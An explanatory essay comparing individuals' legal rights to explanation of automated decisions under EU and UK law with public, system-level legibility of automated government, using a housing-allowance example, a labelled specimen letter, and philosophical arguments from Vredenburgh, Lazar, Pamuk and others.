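# Individual rights to explanation and the legibility of automated government as a whole

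## How does explaining one decision differ from understanding a whole system?

A right to explanation legally entitles a person affected by an automated decision to learn the reasons for it. Public agencies use software to help decide benefit claims, visa applications and tax inspections, and banks use it for loans. Data protection law in the European Union and the United Kingdom gives the affected person a version of this right, and the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, adds another. These rights all concern one person's case, whereas system-level legibility is the ability of outsiders to see how a whole decision system behaves, changes and acts on other systems. This includes seeing how many claims an agency refuses and whose, what has changed since last year, and what a refusal leads to in other offices. An agency could give every claimant true reasons while the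 public learned very little about the system as a whole, and that possibility matters most if people are gradually losing control of the institutions that govern them.

### One refused claim

Suppose a tenant applies to a national benefits agency for a housing allowance. The agency's software predicts that her monthly income will average €1,650 over the coming year, which is above the €1,600 limit, so it refuses the claim. No official looks at the case before the letter goes out. The claimant will have questions, and so will a member of parliament who voted for the allowance and now hears that refusals are rising.

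| The claimant asks | The legislator asks |
|---|---|
| Which of my data did the agency use, and are they right? | How many claims did the agency refuse this year, and do refusal rates differ between groups? |
| Why did the prediction come out above the limit? | Who chose this way of predicting income, and on what grounds? |
| What would have changed the result? | Did results shift when the agency installed a new version in the spring? |
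| Who can look at my case again? | When officials do look again, how often do they change the outcome? |
| What happens to me now? | Which other offices receive the refusal, and what do they do with it? |

A claimant's questions about a decision are answered in her own file, or could be, but a legislator's questions are about counts, dates and connections between offices, and one claimant's file contains hardly any of these. The two kinds of question sometimes overlap. A claimant who suspects that the agency refuses foreigners more often than other applicants needs the refusal rates as much as the legislator does, and legislators often first learn of a problem from a single constituent.

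### Ways to explain one case

An individual explanation is an account of why one person's case came out as it did, given to that person.

A counterfactual explanation describes how a person's data would have had to differ for the decision to change. For example, if the tenant's October pay had been €1,660 instead of €1,960, the prediction would have been €1,570 and the agency would have granted the allowance. If *f* is the procedure that turns a person's data *x* into a decision, a counterfactual is some other data *x′*, preferably close to *x*, for which *f*(*x′*) ≠ *f*(*x*). Anyone who can run *f* on altered data can find one without inspecting the model.

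A feature-based explanation divides the result among the inputs. Suppose the model's average prediction for tenants who live alone is €1,520. The tenant's high October pay adds €110, a second job adds €45 and a short record with the main employer subtracts €25, for a total of €1,650. The tenant can then see which input changed the prediction most. Shapley values, which come from game theory, break down a prediction in this way, into a baseline plus one contribution for each input.

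A rule-based explanation gives the rule that applied to the case, such as "the agency refuses a housing claim when predicted income exceeds €1,600." This rule is very clear, but it does not explain the prediction, which is the interesting part.

How far anyone can trust an explanation of a single decision depends partly on the model. Douglas (2025), in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making*, separates models simple enough to read from models that only after-the-fact methods can approximate. With a decision tree for loans, an official can follow the branches from income and credit history to the outcome. With a large neural network, the official must use Shapley values or LIME, a technique that fits a simple model to the complex one's behaviour around a single case. Because these methods only approximate the model, Douglas concludes that a right to explanation is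 feasible only where the model itself is interpretable. That seems too strong for counterfactuals, because running even an opaque model again on changed data gives an exact answer about that change, provided the agency has kept the version that decided the case.

Computer scientists also distinguish local explanations, which cover a model's output for one case, from global explanations, which cover its behaviour over all cases. The tenant's counterfactual and her list of contributions are local explanations. The €1,600 rule is a small part of a global explanation, but it is also useful to her.

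### The distinction of 2017

Much of the legal debate uses the distinction between explaining "system functionality" and explaining "specific decisions" from *Why a right to explanation of automated decision-making does not exist* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, 2017). An explanation of system functionality covers a system's general logic, significance and envisaged consequences. The paper's examples include requirements specifications, decision trees and classification structures. An explanation of a specific decision gives the reasons and circumstances of one case, such as the weight each feature carried.

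What a lender can explain also depends on timing. Before a decision, the lender can tell a customer only about the scoring system's functionality, meaning which types of data it considers, what the score is for, and how it may affect the interest rate. Afterwards, the lender can also explain how this customer got this score. Wachter and colleagues allow one exception: if the model is simple or linear and the lender discloses all of it, customers can in principle work out the reasons for their own decision in advance.

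"System functionality" overlaps with system-level legibility but concerns only a system's design. A person could know the full design of the housing software and still not know that it refused 9 per cent of claims last year and 14 per cent this year, or that officials have stopped correcting it.

### What there is to see in a whole system

System-level legibility concerns the whole decision system, which consists of the model and its data, decision rule, staff and outcomes. Staff are included because the same model can have very different effects in an office that checks its output and in one that does not.

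One part of legibility is the system's behaviour across all its cases. This includes refusal rates, error rates, differences between groups of claimants, and the part that officials play. One measure of the officials' part is the override rate, the share of machine recommendations they change. A low rate may mean that the recommendations are good or that officials have stopped reading them. A planted-case test, which hides known errors in the reviewers' workload and counts how many they catch, can help to tell these apart.

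Understanding a whole system also includes knowing about drift, which is a change in the system's behaviour over time caused by new versions, new data or new habits among its staff. The tenant got one decision from one version of the system on one day. Her letter could be accurate even if an identical claim had succeeded in March, so she couldn't tell from it whether the system had drifted.

Understanding a whole system also requires knowing how it interacts with other systems. A housing refusal may enter a register that a debt-collection office consults, and that office's software may then rate the tenant as a worse risk. Each office can explain its own step correctly even if no one has described the whole sequence.

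Legislatures can impose an aggregate transparency duty, which requires agencies to publish or report facts about all of a system's decisions, such as rates, version changes and the part played by staff. Some governments already have registers and reporting duties of this sort. The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk proposes a more demanding idea, system-level justification, in which the officials responsible publicly defend a system's aims, design choices and social effects. Where neither exists, claimants and journalists can still try to infer how a system behaves by pooling many people's explanations, complaints or personal data.

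### Where the discretion went

Automation made the legislator's questions more pressing because it changed who exercises discretion. Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described the change in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), drawing on Dutch student grants and traffic fines. In a street-level bureaucracy, an official deals with the applicant and interprets the rules case by case. In a screen-level bureaucracy, the official still handles the case, but forms and software steer most steps. In a system-level bureaucracy, the software decides, and officials no longer handle ordinary cases. The remaining staff build and maintain the system, manage the process or answer the public's questions.

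Automation moves discretion from caseworkers to the lawyers and system designers who translate a statute into data fields, definitions and thresholds. For example, the designers chose to predict the tenant's income from her last three months of pay. A caseworker who looked at her October payslip could have asked whether it included a one-off payment, but the designers set one rule for every claimant with irregular earnings, perhaps two years before she applied. An individual explanation can accurately show how that rule affected her, but it need not mention the people who chose the rule, who have never seen her file.

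Bovens and Zouridis wrote about software that applied written rules. When a model learns from data, its designers have even more to decide before the first claimant applies. Dirutigliano and Baldini (2025), in *The Right to Explanation*, point out that bias can enter when designers select and weight features, assemble training data or tune the algorithm, and that choosing to leave out a criterion can itself produce unfair results.

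Structural loss of human control happens when many small delegations together reduce people's ability to steer, correct or reverse what institutions do. An agency might let software sort its claims, then let it decide the easy ones, and eventually lose the staff who knew how to decide the hard ones, with a sensible reason for each step. Jan Kulveit and colleagues, in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), describe this kind of process across whole societies.

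### What EU data protection law gives one person

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects for them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. A benefits agency would normally need an authorising law. *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO* (Wendehorst and Dorffner, 2025), a legal opinion for Austria's social ministry, treats three safeguards as the minimum: the person can obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

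The word "solely" in Article 22 has been difficult to interpret. The article still applies if a human merely passes on the machine's output. For human involvement to change that, the official needs the training and authority to depart from the output. But Wendehorst and Dorffner explain that many lawyers thought the article no longer applied once an official examined the individual case, even if that official tended to defer to the machine. The EU's Court of Justice widened the article's scope in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. An automated credit score now counts as a decision itself if another company's choice to deal with the person depends decisively on it.

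Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR lets anyone subject to an automated decision ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and for the significance and envisaged consequences of the processing. Wachter and colleagues argued in 2017 that this amounted to a limited "right to be informed" about how the system functions. Only Recital 71, part of the regulation's non-binding preamble, mentions an explanation of the decision reached, and the drafters appeared to have deliberately left such a right out of the binding text.

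In February 2025 the Court of Justice decided otherwise, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, known in the judgment as CK, a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. When CK asked why, the agency sent her a score that showed very good credit standing. Austrian courts had ordered a proper explanation in 2019, and she was still trying to have that order enforced. The Court held that CK could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. It described this as a genuine right to an explanation covering both the functioning of the mechanism and its result, which Wachter and colleagues had kept apart. The Court gave the right a practical purpose, reasoning that people who do not understand the reasons for a decision cannot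 effectively contest it.

Dirutigliano and Baldini use Jenna Burrell's list of three kinds of opacity, and the judgment deals with each. First, companies keep systems secret to protect intellectual property. The Court held that a company claiming a trade secret must hand the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests case by case, so Austria could not keep its general rule in favour of business secrets. Second, some systems make sense only to people who read code. Sending the claimant a complex formula or a description of every step therefore does not count as an explanation, because neither is concise and intelligible. Third, some systems may be too complex for anybody to understand, but the company must still explain them. Douglas's doubt is strong here, because an approximation produced by LIME is not obviously an account of what the agency "actually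 applied". However, the Court suggested that it may be enough to tell people how far a variation in their data would have led to a different result, which is in effect a counterfactual explanation.

An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted Dun & Bradstreet to disclose the scores that the same calculation rule had produced in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the account she received. The list would have given a wider view of the scoring system by showing how the rule treated cases over a whole year. The Court of Justice did not give claimants a right to such a list. If an explanation contains other people's protected data, those data go to the authority or court, which decides how much the claimant may see.

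### The AI Act and the date of Article 86

Article 86 of the AI Act applies when a deployer, meaning the organisation using the system, bases a decision on output from a high-risk AI system listed in the Act's Annex III, except safety components of critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal effects or a similarly significant effect on a person, and that person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision, according to the text of *Article 86* on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Annex III includes systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim essential benefits, so it covers the housing allowance.

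The article's main advantage over the GDPR is that it can apply even when a human took the decision. Its drafters meant it to be wider than Article 22. A recital refers to decisions based mainly on the system's output, but Wendehorst and Dorffner think that in principle any use capable of substantially influencing the result is enough, since otherwise the article would add nothing. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so the GDPR takes precedence for a fully automated refusal.

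Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act with effect from 27 July 2026. Its official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, postpones Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which keeps the Act's general application date of 2 August 2026, as the consolidated wording in Holistic AI's *Article 113* confirms. The right to an explanation therefore already applies on paper.

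The claimant may have trouble using the Article 86 right in practice. Article 26(11), which requires that people be told when a high-risk system took part in a decision about them, belongs to the postponed Section 3. Until December 2027, she has a right to ask about a system that Article 26(11) does not yet require anyone to tell her about. Wendehorst and Dorffner noted before the postponement that people often learn only from this notice that there is anything to ask about. They would put some burden on an organisation to account for its decision where there are objective signs that it used such a system. Article 6(2), which classifies Annex III systems as high-risk, is also postponed, and a deployer could argue that no system meets the description in Article 86 until Article 6(2) applies.

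A transitional rule creates a bigger difficulty for benefit claims. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems that were in service before the new date only if the design of those systems changes significantly on or after that date. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Read literally, this lets an agency with software already in use put off Article 86 along with everything else, possibly until August 2030. A claimant could reply that the legislature kept the August 2026 date for Article 86 and cannot have meant it to cover almost nothing for over a year. Wendehorst and Dorffner make the same kind of argument about the article's scope. The wording still supports the literal reading, so a tenant in December 2026 would do better to rely on the GDPR if she can.

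### The United Kingdom since February 2026

Section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR, on automated decision-making, with new articles. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes a shift from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive scheme that depends on safeguards. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and are not retroactive. While the bill was before Parliament, Public Law Project, a legal charity, objected that, except for decisions using "special category" data, it would remove the existing right not to have significant decisions made by computers alone.

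Most people are left with Article 22C, which entitles them to information about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the UK's data protection regulator expects in its draft guidance that this information will be specific to the decision, so a general leaflet about the software would not be enough.

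These safeguards cover only decisions with "no meaningful human involvement". Huq (2026) points out in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that they do not apply when an official is meaningfully involved, even if the software materially influenced the result. If a conscientious caseworker had read the prediction about the tenant, thought about it and signed, the tenant would have had no claim under Article 22C, although the EU's Article 86 was written for exactly this situation.

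Huq looks to older public law to fill part of the gap. Since the *Tameside* case of the 1970s, English courts have expected public authorities to take reasonable steps to inform themselves before deciding. Huq argues that an official who relies heavily on an AI recommendation should inquire into the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case. If courts agreed, one person's lawsuit could depend on evidence about the whole system. But the authority chooses in the first instance what to inquire into, and a court steps in only if no reasonable authority could have thought those inquiries sufficient.

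### A specimen letter

The letter below is an invented reply to the tenant, containing the elements that the GDPR, Article 86 and Article 22C together require. It explains what part the software played, which data it used and how, what effect different data would have had, what follows from the refusal and how she can challenge it. An agency could send every refused tenant an accurate letter like this without disclosing its refusal rate or when it last updated the software.

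> Dear Ms Lind,
>
> On 3 November 2026 you applied for a housing allowance. We refused your claim on 17 November. This letter explains why, and what you can do about it.
>
> A computer program made the decision. No member of our staff looked at your claim first. The program predicts a tenant's average monthly income for the next twelve months. For people who live alone, it refuses the allowance if the prediction is above €1,600.
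>
> The program predicted €1,650 for you. It used your pay for August (€1,480), September (€1,510) and October (€1,960), the fact that you have a second job, and the date you started your main job. These data come from the national payroll register.
>
> The program starts from €1,520, its average prediction for tenants who live alone. Your October pay added €110, because the program treats a recent rise in pay as likely to last. Your second job added €45. Your short time in your main job took off €25.
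>
> If your October pay had been €1,660, the prediction would have been €1,570 and we would have granted the allowance.
>
> Because of this decision, we will not pay you a housing allowance from 1 December. Your other benefits stay the same. You may apply again at any time.
>
> If the October figure is wrong, or includes a payment you will not receive again, please tell us. You can send us your comments, contest the decision, or ask a member of staff to decide your claim afresh. That person can see all the data and has the authority to change the result. Please write to us by 15 January 2027. You can also ask for a copy of the data we hold about you.
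>
> Yours sincerely,
> Housing Allowance Office

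## Who is owed an explanation, the affected person or the public?

Ms Lind's letter gives her what data protection law and the AI Act require. Whether the agency has explained enough depends on why it owes anyone an explanation. A good letter might fully meet a duty based on her own interests. But if the duty is based on the public's claim to control its government, the letter does little, because the agency would also owe an account to people who never applied for an allowance. Philosophers have defended both answers, and a few doubt that there is a right to explanation at all.

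### The interest in arguing one's own case

Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, gives the fullest argument on the individual's side. She takes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon the idea that a right limits decision-makers' discretion. Such a limit must protect a weighty and widespread interest that is under threat, and protect it better than the alternatives would. It must also impose a burden that nobody could reasonably reject.

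1. People who live under hierarchical institutions they cannot avoid have a weighty interest in *informed self-advocacy*, the ability to put their interests and values to decision-makers and to pursue them under the institution's rules.
2. Opaque algorithms and opaque bureaucracies threaten that interest.
3. Explanations protect it better than other information does.
4. Institutions can give explanations at a tolerable cost.
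5. People therefore have a right to explanation against these institutions.

Self-advocacy includes influencing the rules, planning one's life to meet them, and getting mistakes corrected. Josef K., the hero of Kafka's *The Trial*, can do none of this because he never learns the charge against him or the procedure.

A sceptic would attack the third premise, since evidence of wrongdoing is easier to provide than an explanation and might do just as well. Vredenburgh answers with the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red" on a personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants don't have a lawyer in the family, and a layperson who hears only that a score was red cannot tell what the employer took it to indicate, or whether the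 employer was right.

Self-advocacy, according to Vredenburgh, requires both a *normative* explanation, which states the relevant rule and the main reasons for it, and a *causal* explanation, which describes the sort of behaviour that generally produces the result the rule rewards. She distinguishes causal explanations from counterfactuals about a model. A borrower would learn what helps people repay loans, which is more useful than learning which input would have changed the score. Ms Lind's letter falls short of this standard. It states that the program treats a recent rise in pay as likely to last, but does not explain why the agency believes that, or why three months of pay are a fair basis for predicting twelve.

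The right to explanation that Vredenburgh defends already extends well beyond individual cases. People cannot influence a rule unless they know the reasons for it before it is applied to them, which is why US agencies must publish their reasons when they invite comments on a proposed rule. She also points out that unfairness is hard to detect in one hiring decision, so US discrimination law relies on statistical patterns and requires employers to justify a practice once a troubling pattern appears. She thinks that explaining a general rule can be enough to correct individual errors. Australia's welfare agency calculated supposed debts by spreading yearly income evenly over the year. Once campaigners publicised this method, people could challenge their debt notices without a detailed account of their own case.

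Vredenburgh moves furthest from explaining individual cases when she responds to the worry about cost. Accurate explanations of a complex system may be too hard for most people to use, simple ones may be too inaccurate to help, and tailoring an explanation to each person would be very expensive. She proposes a high-level description of the rules, along with experts and advocates whom people could consult for free and who would do some of what welfare caseworkers used to do. An expert who sees many clients can act as a "collecting point" and notice patterns that no client could see alone.

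This is much more than a letter, but under this argument a pattern still matters because somebody can use it to plead a case. If the housing agency gradually let its experienced caseworkers go, claimants' ability to advocate for themselves might not suffer for years, until someone appealed and found that nobody in the office could decide the claim without the program. The free experts would also see only the people who came to them.

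*What we owe to decision-subjects* (Grant, Behrends and Basl, 2023) instead bases the individual's claim on a duty of consideration that decision-makers owe to the people they decide about. The duty covers both what decision-makers take the trouble to know and how they act on it, and the paper argues that using automated systems sometimes violates it. On this view, the agency might wrong Ms Lind even if she never meant to contest anything, but the complaint would still be hers and not the public's.

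### The public's claim

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, starts from power. He defines governing as settling, implementing and enforcing the norms by which an institution works. Both governments and large online platforms now do this with software.

1. Those who govern by algorithm have power over people who have no such power over them. This is presumptively in tension with individual freedom, equality between citizens and collective self-determination.
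2. Good results do not remove the objection. Those in power must also follow proper procedures, and they must have the right to govern, which comes from democratic authorisation.
3. Governing power meets these standards only if reasonably competent members of the community can determine that it does. Lazar calls this the *publicity requirement*.
4. They can determine it only if the powerful can explain how decisions were made and by whom.
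5. The powerful therefore owe explanations to the political community.

The argument depends mostly on its third premise. Lazar supports it with the example of a town that chooses a hundred residents by a secret computer lottery to serve as litter constables, and keeps no record. The next day a constable orders a passer-by to pick up some litter. The passer-by cannot check that the constable holds the office, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give the constables any authority. A critic could reply that they have authority and merely lack proof of it. But this reply does not defeat Lazar's more modest argument that people cannot hold officials to standards if they cannot tell whether the officials meet them.

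The difference from Vredenburgh is clearest when a decision is correct. Suppose Ms Lind's income really does average €1,650 over the year, so that she was never entitled to the allowance, but no law allowed the agency to let software refuse claims. She may have little to complain about, but the agency still used a power that the public never gave it, so everyone else has a complaint.

Since the duty is mainly to the community, officials need not explain every decision as they make it. They must be able to explain when asked, and will more often have to explain the whole decision system than a single decision. Lazar wants them to show which rules the software applies and on what evidence, whether it treats like cases alike, whether a trivial change in the data would reverse its results, and who made which choices, with a trail of authorisation that leads back to the electorate. Citizens can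 understand all this without knowing how a neural network works. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) draws on Lazar's work and similarly concludes that legitimacy depends on a public framework that gives reasons and does not require dissecting every output. Where publication would help people to game a system, Lazar would let officials explain themselves to elected representatives in private.

Lazar argues that people can withdraw both consent and authorisation, so both need to be public if anyone is to know whether they still hold. This matters particularly when a system changes slowly. A parliament might approve software that sorts housing claims and discover years later that the software decides them. Accurate letters to claimants would not have prompted the parliament to reconsider. Lazar's argument gives the parliament a reason to demand regular reports on the system, although it does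 not settle how often they should come.

Lazar regards Vredenburgh's argument as complementary to his own, and a government can owe both kinds of explanation. In practice, though, an agency with a limited budget could satisfy one duty while neglecting the other.

### Who gains power from an explanation

Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, thinks that both those who argue for a right to explanation and those who argue from legitimacy have neglected what makes an explanation good. She judges each kind of explanation by how it affects the balance of power between citizens, officials and technical experts.

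Counterfactuals tell people how to get what they want, so they seem to pass easily. If Ms Lind follows hers and turns down extra shifts before she applies again, she may well succeed, but the program will have changed how much she works, and she will have had to take its advice on trust. The agency chose which counterfactual to show her, and a different one might have suited her better. In Pamuk's own, harsher example, a child-protection system might tell parents to undergo treatment or move house if they want their child back, and they have hardly any choice. Human caseworkers also give such instructions, but parents can question a caseworker. Pamuk adds that people who comply make the model's predictions more accurate, which makes the model harder to reform, and that counterfactuals present every refusal as a fact about the applicant.

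This objection is weaker than it may seem. The agency has power over Ms Lind because it controls the allowance, and it would have that power even if it told her nothing. Without the counterfactual, she would be just as dependent and less able to plan. Pamuk accepts that a correct counterfactual increases what a person can achieve, so her argument is against treating the counterfactual as the whole explanation.

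Pamuk objects that technical transparency empowers the wrong people. Disclosing a model's parameters and the weight of each input gives laypeople too much information and also too little, since they need someone to interpret it. Officials often don't understand these systems either, so the interpreters are contractors, often from the company that built the software, who can choose what to emphasise. Pamuk still prefers disclosure to secrecy, but she thinks it lacks a defence of the system in terms of values, which officials can give and a model cannot.

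She lists five things that someone could justify about an algorithmic decision. The right-hand column applies them to the housing allowance.

| What could be justified | What the housing agency would have to defend |
|---|---|
| The outcome in one case | Refusing Ms Lind |
| The decision rule or algorithm | Turning three months of pay into a forecast and refusing above €1,600 |
| The choice of what to optimise | Aiming for the most accurate forecast of income, and not, say, the fewest wrongful refusals |
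| How the algorithm was trained, and how well | Which past tenants it learned from, and how often it is wrong |
| The effects on society | Which groups lose the allowance, and how tenants with irregular work fare against salaried ones |

Counterfactuals deal with the individual outcome, and model transparency deals with the decision rule. Pamuk's system-level justification focuses on the system's aim, training and social effects. Under this approach, officials would explain the political purpose of each technical choice in language the public can follow. Their reasons may be partisan, and citizens may reject them. People would argue about these reasons in legislative committees, public hearings, consultations, newspapers and protests.

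Such a justification still depends on facts that officials control. A minister could defend the housing software sincerely and intelligibly but cite last year's error rate, or omit the group with the worst results. An aggregate transparency duty would give listeners figures to check the defence against, so neither idea is sufficient without the other.

### Answering to the law and answering to the people

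Pamuk takes her view of accountability from the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron (2014), who separates two meanings of the word in *Accountability*. In *forensic accountability*, a tribunal assesses someone's conduct against an established norm, as a court does with a corrupt official. The official answers to the law and not really to any person. In *agent-centred accountability*, an agent answers to a principal, the person on whose behalf the agent acts. Waldron's example is an estate agent, who must tell the client what has been going on. The client decides what counts as good work and may dismiss the agent.

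Waldron argues that an estate agent has to volunteer information to a client, as far as possible in a form the client understands, rather than leave the client to find it out. If officials are the people's agents, they have the same duty to give the public aggregate information about government systems, and public ignorance about those systems is partly their failure.

Pamuk thinks forensic accountability works for offices that simply apply existing law. She argues that machine learning creates new winners and losers, as a new policy does, and so also needs political judgement. She classes Lazar's theory as forensic because it checks systems against familiar procedural standards such as clear rules, non-discrimination and proper authorisation. That description fits the standards but not the rest of the theory. Lazar's officials owe their explanations to the political community, act as its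 proxies and need its continuing authorisation, which sounds much more like Waldron's estate agent. Pamuk and Lazar's main disagreement is over whether officials might still have to answer for the effects of a system that meets every procedural standard. Pamuk says they must, and her best evidence is the British exam results of 2020.

### Three cases

The UK government cancelled A-levels, the school-leaving exams that decide university places, because of the Covid-19 pandemic. It predicted students' grades with an algorithm that applied written rules and involved no machine learning. The algorithm used each school's past results, the ranking of students within the school and their earlier exam results. Almost 40 per cent of students received lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost the most. As Pamuk points out, the education secretary had authorised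 the algorithm, it followed rules, and it did not discriminate on any legally protected ground. It arguably met all of Lazar's standards, but the public condemned it for once again favouring private schools.

Counterfactuals would have been almost useless here. Telling a strong student at a weak school to improve her ranking would have further burdened someone the algorithm had already treated unfairly. Pamuk credits the government's justifications for the system as a whole. The government explained that it wanted to limit grade inflation and keep grades close to past averages, so people could trace the pattern of losses to particular choices. The head of the exams regulator and the most senior civil servant at the education department both resigned.

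The case is weaker evidence than Pamuk suggests, at least for anyone worried about gradual change. A whole cohort received its grades at once, so students could compare their grades with their expectations and with their classmates' grades, and teachers could see the results for a whole year group. The government's account helped people assign responsibility for a pattern they could already see, and Taylor, whose argument comes below, describes the outcry as a response to the results themselves.

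A slow change offers none of these advantages. Suppose the housing agency decides 40,000 claims a year and its refusal rate climbs steadily from 9 to 14 per cent over twelve months. Each month the agency would refuse about fourteen more claims than the month before. The people refused would be spread across the country, wouldn't know each other, wouldn't all hear on the same day, and would have no expected result to compare with. Officials could fully justify the system when they introduced it and say nothing false afterwards, because nobody would have a reason to ask again. To catch the change, someone would have to publish comparable figures at regular intervals, whether or not anyone had complained. There might also be no single choice to blame, whereas the exam algorithm had identifiable designers and a minister.

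The second case is "Catch and Revoke", a policy that the US State Department announced in March 2025. An AI tool searches foreign students' social media for support for Hamas or other designated terrorist groups, and the department revokes the visas of students the tool identifies. It reportedly revoked 1,400 visas in the first month and a half. The government did not show the students any evidence or say how it was using the tool.

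Pamuk therefore has to imagine the explanations. A counterfactual might show a student that she would have kept her visa if she had deleted certain phrases, and every other student would then learn to avoid them. A technical disclosure might show that verses from the Quran weighed heavily in the tool's output, without settling whether the tool linked them to terrorism automatically or only in some contexts. A system-level justification would cover how the developers defined "terrorist" and "antisemitic", whose speech they used for training, how the policy affected different nationalities, and how the government weighed wrongful revocations against missed sympathisers. A legislature would need to ask about all of these. But the counterfactual would be extremely useful to a student whose joke the tool had misclassified, since it would show her exactly what to contest.

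By contrast, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania runs a very open system. Its Family Screening Tool gives a risk score to each child reported to the county, using records from health, welfare, housing, court and jail systems. Call screeners use the score and their own judgement to decide whether to send an investigator. The county published much of its data and its methods, commissioned outside evaluations and an ethics study, and let a researcher watch the screeners at work.

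Experts disagreed about whether the tool was biased. A paper by the tool's designers reported that it reduced racial bias, and a commissioned evaluation found no significant bias. Other researchers found racial disparities in the predictions, which had less effect only because screeners distrusted the tool, and the writer Virginia Eubanks argued that it discriminated against poor families. Pamuk blames the stalemate on the lack of a public justification. County officials had never explained their aims and trade-offs in a forum that the affected families could easily reach.

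She is probably right that more data would not settle which disparities matter. But the finding about the screeners is what a citizen would want to know about human control, and officials could easily have defended the tool in good faith without being aware of it. Researchers discovered it by studying how the staff worked. The Allegheny case suggests that the public has to depend on experts when government is open but doesn't justify what it does, and that a justification alone would leave out much of what those experts discovered.

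### Do automated systems have reasons to give?

All these arguments depend on somebody being able to produce the explanations, which Taylor (2023) doubts in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*. On her account, an explanation has to identify something that made a difference to the decision, at whatever level of detail suits the person's purpose. A mortgage applicant might learn that her short loan history made the difference. That may be enough if she wants to try again, but to find out whether the lender is fair, she has to ask why loan history counts. A long history might be a good sign of responsible borrowing, or it might simply correlate with wealth.

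A right to explanation faces three difficulties. It may be impossible to extract the factors that made a difference to a decision from a very complex model. Even where it is possible, people often want the reasons behind those factors, and a machine has no reasons. Finally, taking the right seriously would mean scrutinising banks, schools, hospitals and police forces far more closely than anyone ever scrutinised bank managers, and the benefits would have to justify that burden.

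The first difficulty matters less for counterfactuals, which an agency can find even for an opaque model. As for reasons, Pamuk's proposal avoids the problem by asking officials why they chose a target, which doesn't require explaining the machine. Taylor allows that a system might have reasons "by proxy" in this way, but notes that institutions usually keep those secret too, though a legislature can change that. The burden is a more serious difficulty, especially for anyone who wants tailored explanations of every decision rather than one good account of each system.

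Taylor recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes. If a system consistently favours the rich or reduces social mobility, people have grounds to act without first finding out why. She compares this with Kate Manne's account of misogyny, which is based on what women face rather than what misogynists feel. Taylor admits that she has not developed this approach, and that it is unclear how well information about outcomes would protect fairness or individual autonomy.

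This scepticism about the individual right helps the case for legibility. Nobody can judge outcomes in bulk without refusal rates, error rates and comparisons between groups, so it becomes an argument for a duty to publish them. But some explanation would still be needed to work out whether a rise in refusals came from a software update or from a rise in wages. Ms Lind also could not learn from a table of outcomes that the agency has mistaken a one-off payment for a pay rise.

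Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, would not be persuaded by her example. They agree that an explanation is sometimes the only way to catch an unjustified decision, but think such cases "too rare and scattered" to support a right. Their rarity has to be judged across all decisions, and it surely varies from one agency to another. An agency that never checks a sample of its refusals cannot know how rare such cases are.

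### Enforcing a duty to everyone

Ms Lind can complain to a regulator or a court about a bad explanation, but it is much less obvious who can complain if the agency fails to explain its refusal rate to the public. Thomas Hobbes thought this problem made it impossible for a ruler to answer to the people. In his view, a people needs a ruler because it is a crowd with conflicting interests, and such a crowd cannot act as a single principal and hold its agent to account.

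Waldron replies that a people, once united under one government, can communicate and organise independently of it. He also argues that officials answer to individuals, to groups and minorities, and to everyone together, and that each can demand an account without waiting for the others. On his view, an official may not turn a questioner away by saying that public business does not concern her. The duty holds even without a threat of dismissal, because giving the account is itself part of what an agent owes. If he is right, a duty to everyone is no weaker morally than a duty to one person, and more people are entitled to ask for the account.

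In practice it is often weaker. Waldron concedes that individuals and minorities cannot remove officials, though they can embarrass them with questions. Asking takes effort, and each citizen gains very little from learning the refusal rate of a benefit she doesn't claim. The exam students had more reason to ask because they had lost something valuable that week.

A legislature can make up for this by giving someone the job of demanding explanations. Gillis and Simons (2019), in *Explanation < Justification*, define accountability as requiring an institution to justify its choices to a person or body with real powers of oversight and enforcement. Writing mainly about companies under the GDPR, they argue that regulators with information, resources and powers can do this better than isolated individuals who have rights but little expertise. Waldron adds that bodies in the middle of the chain,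 such as a parliamentary committee, have a duty to the public to demand the account, as well as a right to it. Individual enforcement is less impressive, as CK's long struggle with the Austrian credit agency showed.

Giving the job to a regulator has its own risk. Gillis and Simons quote the political theorist Craig Borowiak's warning that accountability institutions can throw a "veil of legitimacy" over abuses and drain the public's energy to object. A regulator that collected refusal rates but never published them might have both effects.

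Oversight by a public body cannot replace the individual's claim to an explanation when the public doesn't mind what is happening. On Lazar's account, officials answer primarily to the political community that authorises them, and foreign students in the United States have no vote in that community. Even if Congress heard a complete and honest justification of "Catch and Revoke" and approved of the policy, a student whose post the tool had misread would still need to know why she lost her visa.

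## What does a true explanation of one decision leave out?

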